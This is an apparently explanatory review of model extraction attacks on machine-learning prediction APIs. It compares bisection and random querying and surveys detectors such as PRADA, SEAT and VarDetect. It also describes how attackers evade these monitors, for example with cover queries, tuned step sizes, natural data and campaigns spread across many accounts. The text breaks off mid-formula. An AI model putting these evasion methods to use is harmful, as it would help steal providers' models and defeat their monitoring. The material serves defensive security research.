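# Query efficiency and detectability in model extraction attacks

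## Stealing a model through its query interface

A model extraction attack copies a machine-learning model through the interface its owner offers to customers. The owner keeps the model on a server. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and receives the model's output, usually for a small fee. An attacker does the same, but saves each input with its output and trains a second model on these pairs. The original is called the victim model, and the copy is called the substitute model. Each input sent to the victim model is a query, and the number of queries the attacker can send is the query budget.

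Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this form of the attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They tried it on Amazon and BigML, which hosted customers' models and answered queries to them, but attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one of these, a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service, took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy matched the original on every input they tested.

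Some attackers copy a model to avoid paying for its predictions or to sell the copy. Others want a private model to practise on. For example, a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can privately test messages until one gets through. The same procedure applies to language models, where the queries are prompts and the outputs are text. When a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model, this is usually called distillation.

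### What each answer gives away

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the model returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access: the most likely label alone, that label with a confidence score, the scores of the top few labels, the scores of all labels, and the logits (the raw numbers the model uses to compute its scores).

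Whether the interface returns confidence scores or only labels can matter more than how the attacker chooses queries. Logistic regression, a classifier with one weight for each of its *d* input features and one constant, reports a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input, w the list of weights and β the constant. Rearranging gives w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p)), a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can almost always solve for the whole model with d + 1 queries at random points. When Tramèr and colleagues returned only labels, an older attack on linear classifiers needed about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and less if the attacker can already partly predict it.

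### What counts as a good copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy from fidelity as goals of extraction. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the substitute gives the correct answer, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. If the victim mistakes huskies for wolves, a substitute with high fidelity does too, while an accurate one does not. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy. Someone who wants to find inputs that fool the victim needs fidelity, because the substitute has to reproduce the victim's mistakes. The extreme case is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

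Fidelity also depends on which inputs the attacker checks. Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement both on held-out data of the kind the victim trained on and on points spread evenly over the input space, and the two measurements can differ a lot. Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated attacker every advantage on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, including the victim's random seeds. The copy matched the victim on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of inputs made of uniform noise. At least for networks like these, there is a limit to the fidelity an attacker can reach by training on the victim's answers, and more queries of the same sort may not raise it.

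*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) defines an extraction attack by three numbers. The attacker may send at most *q* queries, the error of the copy must be at most ε, and the attack must succeed with probability at least γ whichever model of the given class the server holds. For a given measure of error, one attack is more query-efficient than another if it reaches the same ε and γ with a smaller *q*.

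### Choosing the queries

Active selection means using earlier answers to choose the next queries, so that each is as informative as possible. Random querying means drawing queries from a fixed source without regard to earlier answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that active selection is the same idea as active learning, an older branch of machine learning in which each label takes money or effort to obtain and the learner may choose which examples to have labelled. A model extraction attacker is in the same position, except that the labels come from somebody else's model.

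In one version, which Tramèr and colleagues call adaptive retraining, the attacker uses the first part of the query budget on random points and trains a rough substitute. In each later round, the attacker queries points near the substitute's decision boundary, where its labels are least certain, and retrains it. Against linear classifiers that return only labels, the attack needed 827 queries on average to produce a copy that matched the victim on over 99% of inputs. On the small neural networks in the same tests, choosing points this way gave little benefit over uniform random points, and each copy took 108,200 queries. Later attacks did better on neural networks. *ActiveThief*, a 2020 attack that selects inputs on which the substitute is uncertain, reaches higher agreement with fewer queries, according to a survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

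The attacker also chooses where the queries come from. A natural query is an input taken unchanged from real data, such as a photograph or a user's message. A synthetic query is one that the attacker generates or alters by computation. Either kind can be active or random. For example, an attacker can make active, natural queries by picking the most informative photographs from a large collection, or random, synthetic queries by sending images of pure noise, which no customer would send.

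Attackers can also save queries without active selection, by changing how they train the substitute. Jagielski and colleagues gave their simulated attacker unlabelled images and a training method, MixMatch, that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. Against a victim that recognises house numbers, the substitute reached 95.82% accuracy with 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 94.25% with 4,000. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, MixMatch reached 87.98% and ordinary training 86.51% with the same query counts. MixMatch therefore needed a sixteenth as many queries, and none of them had to depend on an earlier answer.

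### Why attackers count their queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), a paper on detecting model extraction, gives three reasons for an attacker to limit the number of queries: to avoid detection, to save money, and to get by with few natural samples, which may be hard to collect.

Cost was little obstacle to model extraction in the early experiments. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the 108,200 queries for a small neural network would have cost about $11. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the price of extracting most linear classifiers at nine cents. A BigML customer who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions from a decision tree would have saved money by extracting it. Providers still usually charge per query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), and large models take far more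 queries to extract, so price does become an obstacle at some scale. Providers also cap how many requests an account may send in a minute or a day, which makes attacks that need many queries take longer.

Exposure is different in kind. Every query leaves a record with the provider, and the attacker cannot take it back.

### Ten queries or two thousand

A very small victim model shows how many queries active selection can save. Suppose the model takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is at least some threshold *w*, and no otherwise. The attacker knows all this except *w*, and wants to find it to within 1/1024.

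Bisection narrows *w* from the interval between 0 and 1 to an interval 1/1024 wide in ten queries. The attacker queries the midpoint of the interval that must contain *w*, keeps the half consistent with the answer, and repeats. Suppose *w* is 0.3. The first query, 0.5, gets a yes, so *w* is at most 0.5. The second, 0.25, gets a no, so *w* is above 0.25. The next three queries are 0.375 (yes), 0.3125 (yes), and 0.28125 (no). Each answer halves the interval, and after the tenth the attacker knows that *w* lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008.

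Suppose instead that the attacker sends *n* points at random. The attacker then knows only that *w* lies between the highest point that got a no and the lowest that got a yes. The chance that no point falls within a distance *t* above *w* is (1 − t)^n. Integrating this over *t* gives an expected distance of about 1/(n + 1) from *w* to the next point above it, provided *w* is not close to an end of the line. The same holds below *w*, so the expected width of the gap is about 2/(n + 1), and the attacker needs 2,047 queries to bring it down to 1/1024. Most of these queries add no information. For example, once 0.5 has returned a yes, a query at 0.8 is certain to return a yes too.

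In general, the number of queries needed grows as log(1/ε) with bisection and as 1/ε with random querying. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite similar savings for linear classifiers with many features, under some assumptions about the data. In the worst case, however, active selection is hardly better than random querying. For example, if the victim model outputs yes only inside one short interval on the line, a no gives little information about where that interval is, so the attacker has to find it by chance before bisection can begin.

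The ten bisection queries follow the same spacing whatever the value of *w*. The second lies exactly 1/4 from the first, the third 1/8 from its nearest predecessor, the fourth 1/16, and the tenth 1/1024. Among ten random points, the tenth lies about 1/20 from the nearest of the other nine on average, and the distance varies widely from one draw to the next. An attacker can send the 2,047 random queries in one batch, but a bisecting attacker has to wait for each answer before sending the next query.

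### What a detector decides

A detector is a rule for deciding whether to raise an alarm about a query stream, the sequence of inputs a provider receives from one or more accounts. It typically computes a score from a batch of queries and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, state the task formally. Write P_b for the distribution of benign traffic, meaning the queries of users who are not extracting the model, and P_a for the distribution of the attacker's queries. A window of traffic T contains a share ρ of attack queries, and h(T) = 1 means an alarm. The provider wants to

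maximise Pr[h(T) = 1 | T drawn from (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a]

while keeping

Pr[h(T) = 1 | T drawn from P_b] ≤ α.

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot lower either, so a detection rate is nearly meaningless without its false-alarm rate. Providers have plenty of past benign traffic but seldom any labelled attacks, so Liu and colleagues set their threshold from benign traffic alone. They score many benign batches against one another and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.

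The number of false alarms also depends on whether the rate applies to weeks or to accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) sets a limit of false alarms in at most 1% of weeks without an attack, or about one every two years. A provider that applied the same 1% rate to each of 100,000 accounts every week would wrongly flag 1,000 customers a week.

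Two crude detectors are enough to catch both attackers on the threshold model. One flags any account that sends more than 1,000 queries, which catches the random attacker but misses the bisecting one. The other flags an account if its second query lies within 1/4 of the first, its third within 1/8 of an earlier query, and so on down to 1/1024 for the tenth. It always catches the bisecting attacker. For a user who sends random points, the *k*-th query meets the condition with probability at most 2(k − 1)/2^k. Multiplying these bounds for the second through tenth queries shows that such a user is flagged with probability at most 9!/2^45, or about one in 97 million.

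That false-alarm rate is unrealistically low because it is based on the assumption that honest users query at random. A loan applicant who enters an income of 40,000, then 30,000, then 35,000 to see where the answer changes is also bisecting. A realistic false-alarm rate has to be measured on real customers' queries.

### Volume and pattern

An attacker can be conspicuous by sending too many queries or by sending queries that together look unlike benign traffic. Such a pattern may not be visible in any single query. The number 0.3125, for example, looks ordinary on its own. Liu and colleagues make the same point about extraction prompts for language models, many of which come from natural text or ordinary task inputs.

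There is good evidence that the pattern of queries alone can reveal an attack. Khilar simulated extraction campaigns inside logs of real chat traffic, spreading the queries over accounts that each sent about as many as a typical user, so that counting queries per account would not expose them. When the accounts drew their prompts from existing training datasets, a monitor that compared the accounts' topics detected the campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. The attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, a far larger share than a big provider would face, which made the campaigns easier to detect.

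Those prompts came from fixed collections and clustered on the same topics, which gave the accounts away. Random queries can therefore be conspicuous when their source differs from what customers send. Queries can easily be both inefficient and conspicuous. Testing 1,023 evenly spaced points would also find the threshold on the line to within 1/1024, but it would take about a hundred times as many queries as bisection and form an even more obvious pattern. Providers also cannot count on an attacker's queries looking unusual. *T2S* (2026), a paper on watermarking models against extraction, notes that many defences assume a visible difference between attackers' queries and legitimate ones, and that malicious users are hard to identify in practice.

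Bisection saves about two thousand queries but leaves an unmistakable trace. An attacker using MixMatch also saves thousands, without the saving itself showing in the query stream. For attackers who save queries by choosing them, it is harder to say whether a query that reveals more about the victim model always looks less like a customer's, or does so only in the cases that are easiest to illustrate.

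## Detecting extraction from the distances between queries

Ten bisection queries on a line are easy to recognise because the gaps between them shrink in a fixed order. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, so a stream of such images doesn't fit on a line, but a provider can still measure how far each image lies from earlier ones. Juuti and colleagues built their detector, PRADA, on these distances. It examines queries together rather than singly, and it needs no information about the victim model's training data. The researchers knew of no earlier generic method for detecting model extraction.

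### Attacks that build each query from an earlier one

PRADA mainly targeted two published attacks, line search and Jacobian-based augmentation. In both, attackers make synthetic queries by moving a calculated distance from inputs they already have.

Line search is bisection in many dimensions. The attacker takes two inputs that the victim labels differently and repeatedly halves the line between them until the query lies very close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues extended the idea from the older attack on linear classifiers to other models by training a substitute on the points it produces. This clearly beat uniform random points on linear classifiers with two classes. It did no better than random points on classifiers with more than two classes, possibly because the attacker has to divide the searches among several boundaries. On small neural networks, it helped as little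 as adaptive retraining did.

Jacobian-based augmentation comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Juuti and colleagues call it the Papernot attack, after its first author. The attacker starts with a few natural images, such as ten of each digit, gets the victim's labels for them and trains a rough substitute. Because the attacker holds the substitute, they can compute how strongly each pixel of an image affects the substitute's score for a given label. These sensitivities form one row of a table called the Jacobian matrix. The next query is

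x′ = x + λ · sgn(J(x)[c])

where x is an image already in the set, c is the label that the victim gave it, J(x)[c] is the row of sensitivities for that label, and λ is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each sensitivity, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. The attacker does this for every image in the set, queries the new images, adds them to the set and retrains. The set doubles each round, so *n* starting images become n · 2^ρ after ρ rounds. A hundred images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

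The 2016 paper tried the attack on a digit classifier that the researchers had trained through MetaMind, an online service. A substitute built from 150 standard test images reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds, and one built from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%. They used the substitutes to design images that would fool the victim, and at the strongest setting reported, 84.24% of the images designed on the more accurate substitute did so. They also tried querying the victim with images of Gaussian noise, but substitutes trained on the answers failed to learn.

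*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version of the attack that needs fewer queries. The attacker starts with n images and doubles the set in each of the first σ rounds, then keeps only κ randomly selected new images in each later round. Over ρ rounds, this takes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With 100 starting images, three rounds of doubling and 400 new images in each of the next seven rounds, the total is 3,600 queries, compared with 102,400 if the set doubled in all ten rounds.

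The attacker's step size affects the distances between queries, no matter how few the attacker sends. In the MetaMind experiment, the step size λ was 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If all 784 pixels move by 0.1, the new image is exactly 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, whatever the original shows. The distance is a little shorter if some pixels have zero sensitivity or are already at the end of the scale. Keeping a random selection of the new images reduces the number of queries with this spacing but doesn't change the spacing.

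### Why customers' distances should look normal

Juuti and colleagues start from the geometric result that the distance between two random points in a bounded region, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution. The inputs to an image model lie in such a region because each pixel has a minimum and maximum value.

The reason is easiest to see for images of random pixels. The squared distance between two of them is a sum of 784 squared differences, one for each pixel, and a sum of many independent terms is nearly normally distributed. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the sum has a mean of 784/6, or about 131, and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The distance is therefore about 11.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. A distance of 2.8 between two such images would almost never occur by chance.

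Customers do not send random pixels, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Juuti and colleagues assume that a customer's queries come from one consistent source and that the distances between them will therefore be close to normally distributed. An attacker, in contrast, mixes natural images with synthetic ones and sets the distances between the synthetic ones.

Theory only loosely supports the assumption that distances between ordinary queries are normally distributed. PRADA uses the distance to the nearest of many earlier queries, and the smallest of many normal values is not normally distributed; it has a longer tail on the low side. Measurements support the assumption better. Juuti and colleagues plotted the distances for 200 ordinary digit images and for 600 photographs of Belgian traffic signs, and both plots were roughly bell-shaped. The attacks they plotted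 produced tall spikes at several values.

### From distances to an alarm

PRADA keeps a separate record for each account. When a query arrives, the victim model assigns it a class, and PRADA measures its distance to every stored query of the same class. PRADA then adds the smallest of these distances to a list, D. It uses Euclidean distance for images, but other kinds of input need their own measure.

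Juuti and colleagues call the stored queries of a class its growing set. A new query joins the set only if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold. This threshold is the mean of the smallest distances that earlier members had when they joined, minus one standard deviation of those distances. The first query of a class joins with a distance of 0 and adds nothing to D. Suppose four images have joined the set for the digit 7, with distances of 0, 9, 7 and 8. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is about 3.5, so the threshold is about 2.5. A new image at distance 8 joins the set and adds its distance to D, while one at distance 2 only adds its distance to D. The threshold can rise as the set grows but never falls.

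This rule saves memory: after a simulated customer had sent 6,000 digit images, PRADA was storing only 3,374 of them, which took 1.9 megabytes. For traffic signs, which are larger colour images, storage after the same number of queries took 28 to 30 megabytes. The rule also affects the distances PRADA measures during an attack. A synthetic image close to the one it was made from often stays out of the set. When the attacker makes a further image from that synthetic one, PRADA may measure the new image's distance from the original instead. Two steps of 2.8 in the same direction would then appear as a single distance of 5.6, which may be why the plots show several spikes.

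Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic on the rest:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are constants based on the expected sorted values of a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and low values mean the distances are far from normally distributed. With three values, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 7, 8 and 9 then give W = 1, and distances of 2, 2 and 9 give W = 0.75, the lowest that three values can produce. Juuti and colleagues tried two other normality tests and chose this one because it separated benign from attack queries most widely.

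PRADA recalculates W after every query and raises an alarm for as long as W is below a threshold, δ. A higher δ catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Juuti and colleagues suggest observing benign traffic for a while and choosing the highest δ that gives no false alarms.

### How soon the alarm came

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two victim models, one for handwritten digits and one for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They used the two earlier attacks and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. T-RND resembles the Papernot attack but moves each image towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps, so that the pixels change by different amounts. COLOR randomly shifts the colours of an image by the same amount in every pixel, without using the victim's answers.

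For benign traffic, they simulated fifteen accounts per model, each sending 6,000 images. Five accounts sent images from the victim model's dataset, five sent images from a similar dataset, and five sent images of random pixels. They also simulated a car approaching a traffic sign, using 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each sequence showing one sign from a decreasing distance. They counted one false alarm for each window of 50 benign queries in which PRADA raised any alarm. The other figures below are the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

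| Victim model | δ | False-alarm rate | Tramèr (line search) | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tested |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without car sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

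PRADA detected the Papernot attack on digits after 120 queries, close to the earliest it could have. It needs more than 100 distances before it can raise an alarm, and the first query in each of the ten classes adds none, so it could not have detected the attack before the 111th query. The first 100 queries were natural images, so about 20 synthetic ones were enough for detection. A four-round version of the attack takes 1,600 queries. On traffic signs, PRADA detected the attack at 430 queries, just as the attacker ran out of natural images.

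An attacker can learn a lot before even an early alarm. Juuti and colleagues estimate how much by training substitutes on the natural images alone. For the Papernot attack on digits, the substitute gave the same answer as the victim on 40.0% of test images. With T-RND's better training method, the same number of natural images gave 82.9% agreement, and the full 102,400 queries raised this only to 97.9%. Stopping the T-RND attacker at 130 queries would have done more to limit their ability to fool the victim. After the natural images, 6.5% of the altered images they designed made the victim give a particular wrong answer, compared with 39.3% after the full attack.

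### Random and line-search queries in one attack

The Tramèr attack uses both random and active querying, so the two can be compared directly. The attacker first sent 5,000 images of uniformly random pixels and then switched to line search. PRADA raised no alarm during the random phase, but it raised one 20 queries after the switch on the traffic-sign model and 560 queries after it on the digit model. The switch changed only the method of choosing queries, not the account, the victim model or the detector.

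PRADA's own removal of outliers probably explains the longer delay on digits. Random-pixel images all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, and the midpoint between two of them lies only half as far from either end. Suppose that a share *p* of the distances on the list sit together at a low value, and that the rest sit together at a value higher by *g*. The low ones are (1 − p)g away from the mean, and the standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)). PRADA discards the low distances if

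(1 − p)g > 3g√(p(1 − p)),

which simplifies to p < 1/10. PRADA would therefore ignore the line search until it made up a tenth of the list. After 5,000 random queries, that happens at about the 556th line-search query, or the 5,556th overall, and the recorded alarm came at 5,560. The traffic-sign distances must have been less tidy, since the same reasoning would predict a similar delay there.

This experiment provides some evidence that active selection is easier to detect than random querying, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because images of random pixels fit the assumption behind PRADA almost perfectly. Simulated customers who sent only such images also raised no alarms, even at high values of δ. The images are obviously noise to anyone who looks at them, so a provider with a different detector could have flagged the attacker thousands of queries earlier.

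The line search was not efficient on these models either. The attack's substitute scored 6.3% for agreement with the victim on digit images after 102,400 queries, and 0.2% on traffic signs after 110,880. It matched the victim well only on random pixels. Both phases were nearly useless for copying the victim's behavior on real images. The spacing of the queries changed at query 5,000, and PRADA detected that change, which had little to do with how much the attacker learned from each query.

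### When the better attack is harder to detect

In the traffic-sign experiments, with 110,880 queries each, the Papernot attack reached 16.9% agreement with the victim, T-RND 47.6% and COLOR 62.5%. At δ = 0.87 and δ = 0.90, PRADA detected the Papernot attack at 430 queries but did not detect T-RND, the opposite of what would be expected if more efficient attacks were easier to detect.

Juuti and colleagues attribute this to T-RND's large step, which produced widely spaced images. The distances between them happened to match those between natural photographs of traffic signs. They had chosen the step size because it gave the best results when designing images to fool the victim, not to escape detection. A smaller step gave better agreement on traffic signs, so an attacker who wanted an accurate copy would have had to give up some accuracy to evade detection in the same way.

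The Papernot attack's regular steps also handicap the attacker. Juuti and colleagues illustrated this on a toy problem with two input features and three classes. If the substitute changes little between rounds, repeated Papernot steps soon produce overlapping queries, and the victim's answers add nothing new. In this example, moving towards random classes spread the queries out, which made them both more informative and less regular.

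COLOR chooses its queries without regard to earlier answers, but PRADA still detected it within 550 queries. On traffic signs, it also reached the highest agreement of the four attacks. Part of its lead over the Papernot attack came from better training, but when Juuti and colleagues trained both substitutes in the same way, colour shifts still reached 63.9% agreement, compared with 39.6% for Papernot steps. Across these four attacks, PRADA responds to artificial spacing between queries, which has little to do with how fast the attacker learns.

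Raising δ to 0.94 lets PRADA detect T-RND at 440 queries, but it also causes many false alarms on the car sequences. Photographs of the same sign lie close together and photographs of different signs lie far apart, so the distances are not normally distributed even though the user is honest. The table's false-alarm rate of 0.1% at δ = 0.94 excludes the car sequences, which is why the rate appears to fall from 0.6% while the threshold becomes stricter. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough to deploy in every setting, and these false alarms come from a very ordinary use of a traffic-sign model, a car driving towards a sign.

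The zero false alarms on the digit model also deserve some caution, because they come from only fifteen simulated accounts. Even if 18% of such accounts caused false alarms, a sample of fifteen would contain none about one time in twenty. All fifteen accounts also drew their images at random from a collection, whereas a customer who rescans the same smudged form several times would send queries much more like the car's stream.

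### Later tests of PRADA

*HODA* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, tested PRADA with 10,000 simulated customers and 10,000 simulated attackers per attack. The victim models classified small colour photographs into either ten or a hundred classes. PRADA wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of customers, but needed more queries to detect attackers than it had on digits. With ten classes, it detected none of the Papernot or T-RND attackers after 100 queries, but 96.7% and 94.2% respectively after 500. With a hundred classes, it detected none after 500 queries, but 67.3% and 73.5% after 1,000.

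Making the alarm more sensitive would not have helped with the shortest query streams, because the scores of attackers and customers overlapped almost completely. A synthetic query stands out only if PRADA has already stored a nearby query in the same class. With 500 queries spread over a hundred classes, each class gets about five, so such pairs are probably rare. The 120 queries that sufficed on digits are therefore a poor guide to how many are needed for a model with many classes.

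*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested PRADA again on a digit model, with δ set to 0.90. One account sent 2,500 attack queries, generated by a variant of the Papernot method with a larger step. Every alarm was correct, but recall was 46.2%. Recall seems to be the share of attack queries that PRADA flagged, so the alarm would have been off for more than half of the attack. A provider that suspends an account at its first alarm would still have stopped the attacker, but one that waits for the alarm to persist might not have.

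PRADA's results also vary on text. Liu and colleagues found that it flagged about a fifth of the batches made up entirely of attack queries on one dataset, and every such batch on another. An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add cover queries to make the distances look normal, which takes an estimated minimum of three to ten extra queries for each useful one. Juuti and colleagues called robust detection "still an open problem" in their slides for the 2019 conference where they presented PRADA. They also recommended that attackers use as much natural data as they can get, because it works better than synthetic data. Natural photographs have no fixed step between them, and *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on another defence, reports that PRADA hardly reacts to them even when 30% come from a dataset unrelated to the victim's task.

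## Detectors based on density, difficulty and whole distributions

PRADA measures only the spacing between queries. Other detectors measure how close queries lie to the victim model's decision boundary, how much they resemble its training data, how difficult they are to classify, or how a large batch of them differs from past traffic. Each of these detectors misses some attacks.

### Queries near the decision boundary

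An attacker who locates a decision boundary by bisection has to send most queries close to it. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) bases a defence for decision trees on this fact. The idea comes from digital watermarking, where attackers trying to remove a hidden mark from an image also search for a boundary, the point at which the mark's detector stops responding.

A decision tree tests one input feature at a time, for example whether a petal is longer than 2.5 centimetres, and these tests divide the input space into boxes called leaves. Tramèr and colleagues copied such trees using confidence scores that differed from leaf to leaf, so they could tell which leaf each query had reached. For each leaf, they changed one feature at a time, found the leaf's edge by bisection, and then explored the leaf on the other side.

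Quiring and colleagues add a strip, called the security margin, along the edges of each leaf. They estimate how the leaf's training data are distributed along each feature and start the strip where the data become rare, so that few honest queries should fall inside it. For each leaf, the monitor computes the share of queries that land in the strip. It then averages these shares over all leaves and raises an alarm when the average, φ, exceeds 0.3.

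Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 100, an edge lies at 37, and the margin extends 5 to either side. A bisecting attacker would query 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and so on. Seven of the first ten queries fall inside the margin, compared with about one in ten for queries spread evenly over the range.

The researchers tried the defence on five small datasets. They trained a tree on half of each dataset and used the other half to imitate an honest user, for whom φ never rose above 0.2. They then ran the attack without the defence, with the defence blocking the attacker once the alarm was triggered, and with 40 cover queries added for each attack query. Each cover query had random feature values.

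| Dataset | Queries to copy the whole tree, no defence | Queries before the alarm | Leaves copied by then | Leaves copied with random cover queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 38 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 871 | 148 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 11% |

On the Iris data, where the tree had only about five leaves, cover queries let the attacker copy the whole tree, but this took 4,412 queries instead of 108. On the College and Wine Quality data, cover queries did not help. The attacker sent 8,974 and 37,406 queries, but only about 219 and 912 of these were attack queries, slightly fewer than the attacker had managed without cover. One likely reason is that random values often fall where training data are rare, which is where the margins are. If so, the defence would also flag some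 attackers who query purely at random.

Real data hid the attack queries better. Attackers who held half of the training data and sent 40 of its records for each attack query copied all five trees completely. Those with a tenth of the data copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves. An attacker needs to lower the ratio in nearly every leaf, so repeating one safe query doesn't help.

This defence is the clearest case of an attack's efficiency making it detectable, but it requires the provider to know where every edge is. That is easy for a tree and hard for a neural network.

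Kesarwani and colleagues proposed another monitor for decision trees in 2018, based on how much of the input space a user's queries have covered. Both random and chosen queries increase coverage, so such a monitor should also catch a patient attacker who never bisects. It would also tend to flag honest customers who send many varied queries. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, point out that the method does not extend to neural networks.

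### Similar pairs in a learned representation

PRADA compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, because shifting a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel. SEAT, a detector that Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, compares images with a similarity encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. It flags accounts with too many pairs of similar queries. This should expose attackers who make each query by altering an earlier one, even if they vary the size of the alteration.

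SEAT worked well on images. According to Liu and colleagues, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. But it failed on text. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to prompts, it flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers, hardly better than choosing accounts at random.

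They also tested an adapted version that counts similar pairs in windows of 1,500 prompts. An alarm for too many similar pairs caught 64.3% of the windows made up entirely of attack queries. An alarm for either too many or too few caught all of them, but false alarms rose from 7.0% to 13.0%. Some of the attack traffic must therefore have been less repetitive than ordinary traffic. Attackers have good reason to vary their prompts because a near-repeat adds little new information, while customers often ask about the same things. A detector that checks only for repetition can thus miss the attackers who use their queries most efficiently.

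### Distance from the training data

Pal and colleagues' VarDetect compares an account's queries with the victim's training data rather than with one another. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Training also pushes these numbers towards a chosen normal distribution.

Pal and colleagues trained the network to map the victim's own training images to a distribution centred on 0 in each of 32 dimensions, and copies of those images blended with random noise to one centred on 5. They used no attack queries in training, but queries that don't resemble the training data tend to land nearer the noisy group. VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far they differ as a set from the training images. It raises an alarm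 when this passes a threshold.

The researchers simulated attackers and customers querying victim models that classified clothing, traffic signs or house numbers. Each attacker sent random noise, altered versions of a few images from the victim's domain, or unrelated photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Each customer sent either images of the classes the victim had been trained on or similar images of other classes, such as other kinds of traffic sign.

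Random noise was the easiest to detect. At a threshold of 1.5, VarDetect flagged it on all three models and never flagged either kind of customer. PRADA, which tests the spacing between queries, had raised no alarm on such images. A density test catches them because no training image looks like noise.

Attacks that used unrelated photographs were the hardest to detect. VarDetect missed them on traffic signs and house numbers at thresholds of 1.0 and above. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.25 also flagged the customers with unfamiliar signs, so only 0.5, of the six thresholds tested, separated every attacker from every customer. A provider would have to find that narrow range without seeing any attacks.

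Pal and colleagues also compared attackers that chose ImageNet photographs at random, chose those on which the substitute was most uncertain, or chose those as different from one another as possible. With 10,000 queries and no defence, these three methods gave copies of the clothing model with 65.1%, 70.3% and 77.7% accuracy. When VarDetect blocked the attackers at the alarm, all three copies had about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Better selection neither helped the attackers avoid detection nor noticeably sped it up. The comparison is coarse, because the alarm came so early that the attackers had little time to select anything, but it does show that the source of the photographs was enough for VarDetect to detect all of them.

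Blocking was less effective against attackers who altered images from the victim's domain. On clothing images, their copy still reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% after 100,000 queries without the defence. As with PRADA, they had probably learned much from their real starting images before the detector flagged them.

VarDetect was also tested against attackers who knew about it. Some mixed their attack queries with ordinary ones. On the clothing model, VarDetect detected them when 15% of their queries were attack queries, but not when 5% were. On traffic signs, it detected attacks that used unrelated photographs only when these made up 25% of the queries. To avoid detection, an attacker would therefore have to send more than about four to seven queries in total for each useful one. Other attackers had full access to the autoencoder and altered their images step by step to move them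 towards the training data. They failed at every step size tried, even after 5,000 steps. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the designers of a defence may not find the best attack on it, and the test covered only handwritten digits.

An autoencoder can also score each query on its own, without the account's history. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) hides part of each image and has a network trained on the victim's data fill it in. If the rebuilt image differs a lot from the original, the query probably came from a different source. This method detects generated images and photographs from other datasets, but it misses the slightly altered images of the Papernot attack, which look so much like the real ones that the network rebuilds them just as well. PRADA detects these altered images fastest.

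To catch them, Xie and colleagues train a second copy of the victim on rebuilt images. Their full score for a query x is

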